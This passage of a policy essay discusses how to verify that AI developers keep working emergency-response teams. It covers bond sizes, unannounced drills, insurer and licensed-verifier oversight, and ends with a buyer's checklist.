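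Mengesha thinks a useful first version would need only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans, and regular tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a crisis. This would be cheap and wouldn't have to wait for an international agreement. Firms without a plan could start from the Coalition for Secure AI's incident response framework, which Hengesbaugh considers useful.

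Mengesha also lists several ways the registry could fail:

- The scenarios could be too narrow to include a crisis that spreads from one field to another, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them.
- Participants could become overconfident and treat a filed plan as if it were preparation.
- Organisations could file detailed plans for show, without the ability or the intention to carry them out.
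- Companies could press the panel to leave out threats that would be expensive to prepare for, while officials could press it to add threats that would expand their own powers.

Mengesha proposes building regular reviews into the design. Mengesha and colleagues would also have governments revisit their scenarios whenever conditions pass a warning point agreed in advance. This should help keep the library up to date, but it does much less about plans filed for show. Emergent's 2012 promise would have looked excellent in a registry because it specified a number of doses, a deadline and a plant.

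Tabletop exercises wouldn't have exposed the problem either. They can show that two officials each expect the other to make a decision, but not whether a rollback works. Some AI companies already rehearse for a disaster, though at least some of these exercises are about politics. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes their preparations. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. Such rehearsals may be good practice for executives and lobbyists, but a hospital can't learn from them how quickly engineers could withdraw a model.

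### How large a bond would have to be

One penalty that Mengesha suggests is forfeiting a bond for failing to act. In the running example, a developer that secretly does without a team saves $200 million a year. The bond deters this only if

yearly chance of exposure × size of bond ≥ $200 million.

If the missing team would come to light only in a real emergency, the yearly chance of exposure is 1% and the bond has to be $20 billion. Unannounced drills bring this down quickly:

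| Yearly chance of exposing a missing team | Bond needed |
|---|---|
| 1% (real emergencies only) | $20 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion |
| 25% | $800 million |
| 50% | $400 million |
| 90% | $222 million |

A $20 billion bond is hardly practical. If the developer lost 5% a year in returns on the money set aside, the bond would cost $1 billion a year, five times as much as the team. A promise to pay later would be cheaper but much less convincing. A developer with only $20 billion within claimants' reach would already lose all of it in the disaster, so it would have nothing left to forfeit. At the same rate of lost returns, a $400 million deposit would cost $20 million a year.

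Drills also deter managers who expect to move on within a few years. If drills have a 50% chance of exposing a missing team each year, a manager who serves for four years has a 94% chance of being caught. Without drills, the chance is about 4%.

Drills can give the wrong result, so the bond has to be somewhat larger. Suppose a good team has a 5% chance of failing through bad luck. Getting rid of the team then raises the chance of forfeiting the bond by 45 percentage points, from 5% to 50%, so the bond has to be about $444 million. An honest developer would still lose an average of $22 million a year. Requiring a second drill before any forfeit would reduce that loss.

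A developer is more likely to keep too small a team than no team. Keeping only half the team would save it $100 million a year. If an easy drill revealed the shortfall only 10% of the time, as it might, the bond would have to be $1 billion to offset the saving. The drill therefore has to be about as demanding as the emergency. Emergent could make small batches of vaccine, and its worst problems appeared when it tried to make a large amount at once.

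A realistic drill might begin with a call to the engineers on a Sunday night. They would have to restore an earlier model on a full-sized copy of the system while one hospital ward worked a shift without AI. Inspectors should test the restoration on a copy first because switching off a live model could hurt patients. If two such drills a year cost $5 million each, they would use up $10 million of the response's $90 million average net benefit.

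The drills also have to be unannounced. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the Baltimore plant, Emergent employees removed tags that flagged a possible quality problem with two containers of vaccine, then put them back that evening. An outside consultant wrote that the purpose seemed to be "to avoid drawing attention" to the containers.

A government that pays for the team may not need a separate bond. It could hold back part of the fee until the team passes a drill, and reclaim earlier payments if the team turns out not to exist. In the example, two years of fees come to $400 million, the same as the bond. The government should keep that money in a separate account at first, since a dishonest supplier could otherwise spend it before anyone finds out.

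### Who should run the drills

Government inspectors can have the legal power to arrive uninvited, and they don't depend on developers for business. But an agency that pays for readiness may have reasons not to inspect closely. HHS officials told GAO that they avoided formally declaring the vaccine plants ready because they would then have owed fees they couldn't afford. They also found it hard to judge a plant that wasn't making anything. A separate agency should therefore do the inspecting, and it would have to hire people who understand AI systems.

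Insurers have a financial reason to be strict. In AI Frontiers, the law professor Gabriel Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned down. Weil argues for making AI developers buy liability insurance and letting the insurers judge the developers' safety.

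This should work best for ordinary accidents. Weil accepts that insurers have no more at stake in an extreme catastrophe than a paid auditor does. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the largest risks. Weil also argues that many of the same precautions, such as better containment, prevent both small and large disasters. This argument is less reassuring for an emergency team, which can handle small incidents well and still fail in a large one.

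The third possibility is a private verifier licensed by the government. On 27 May 2026, Connecticut enacted a law to test this idea, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a trial from July 2027 to June 2030 with at most five verifiers. Each verifier proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable, and how to measure it. Each must also have a conflict-of-interest policy.

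A developer whose model passes can use the result as evidence in some private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not against the state. It loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier, or failed to make a required correction. The department can remove a verifier whose methods prove inadequate. The trial covers the safety of AI models, so it won't test emergency teams unless a verifier chooses to count them among a model's safeguards.

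The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that followed the Great American AI Act draft, would go further and require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit how they manage risk.

Weil objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil argues that the government would need a great deal of expertise to spot lenient verifiers before it could withdraw their licences. If it had that expertise, it would have less need for private verifiers.

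This is a strong objection to letting private firms decide whether a model is safe. It is weaker for drills, because an official can see whether the engineers restored a model within four hours without understanding how it works. The government could also choose the verifier for each drill, pay it from a fee charged to all developers, and occasionally repeat a drill itself, so that the verifier would have no reason to please the developer. This is probably the best arrangement for a response team, with insurers checking the smaller safeguards that affect their own claims.

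### A checklist for buyers

Anyone paying for a standby response should be able to get clear answers on six points before each yearly payment:

| Item | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Staff | The names of the people on call tonight, and proof that they haven't promised the same hours to someone else |
| Authority | The person who can order a shutdown, that person's deputy, and a written statement that neither needs further approval |
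| Access | A recent test showing that the team can get into the systems it would have to isolate or repair |
| Response time | The time the team took in its last drill, from the first call to the end of the task |
| Last drill | The date, whether it was a surprise, who ran it, and what has changed since then, including any new models |
| Secured money | A bank statement, guarantee or insurance contract showing that the call-out money would arrive within days, whatever the cause of the emergency |
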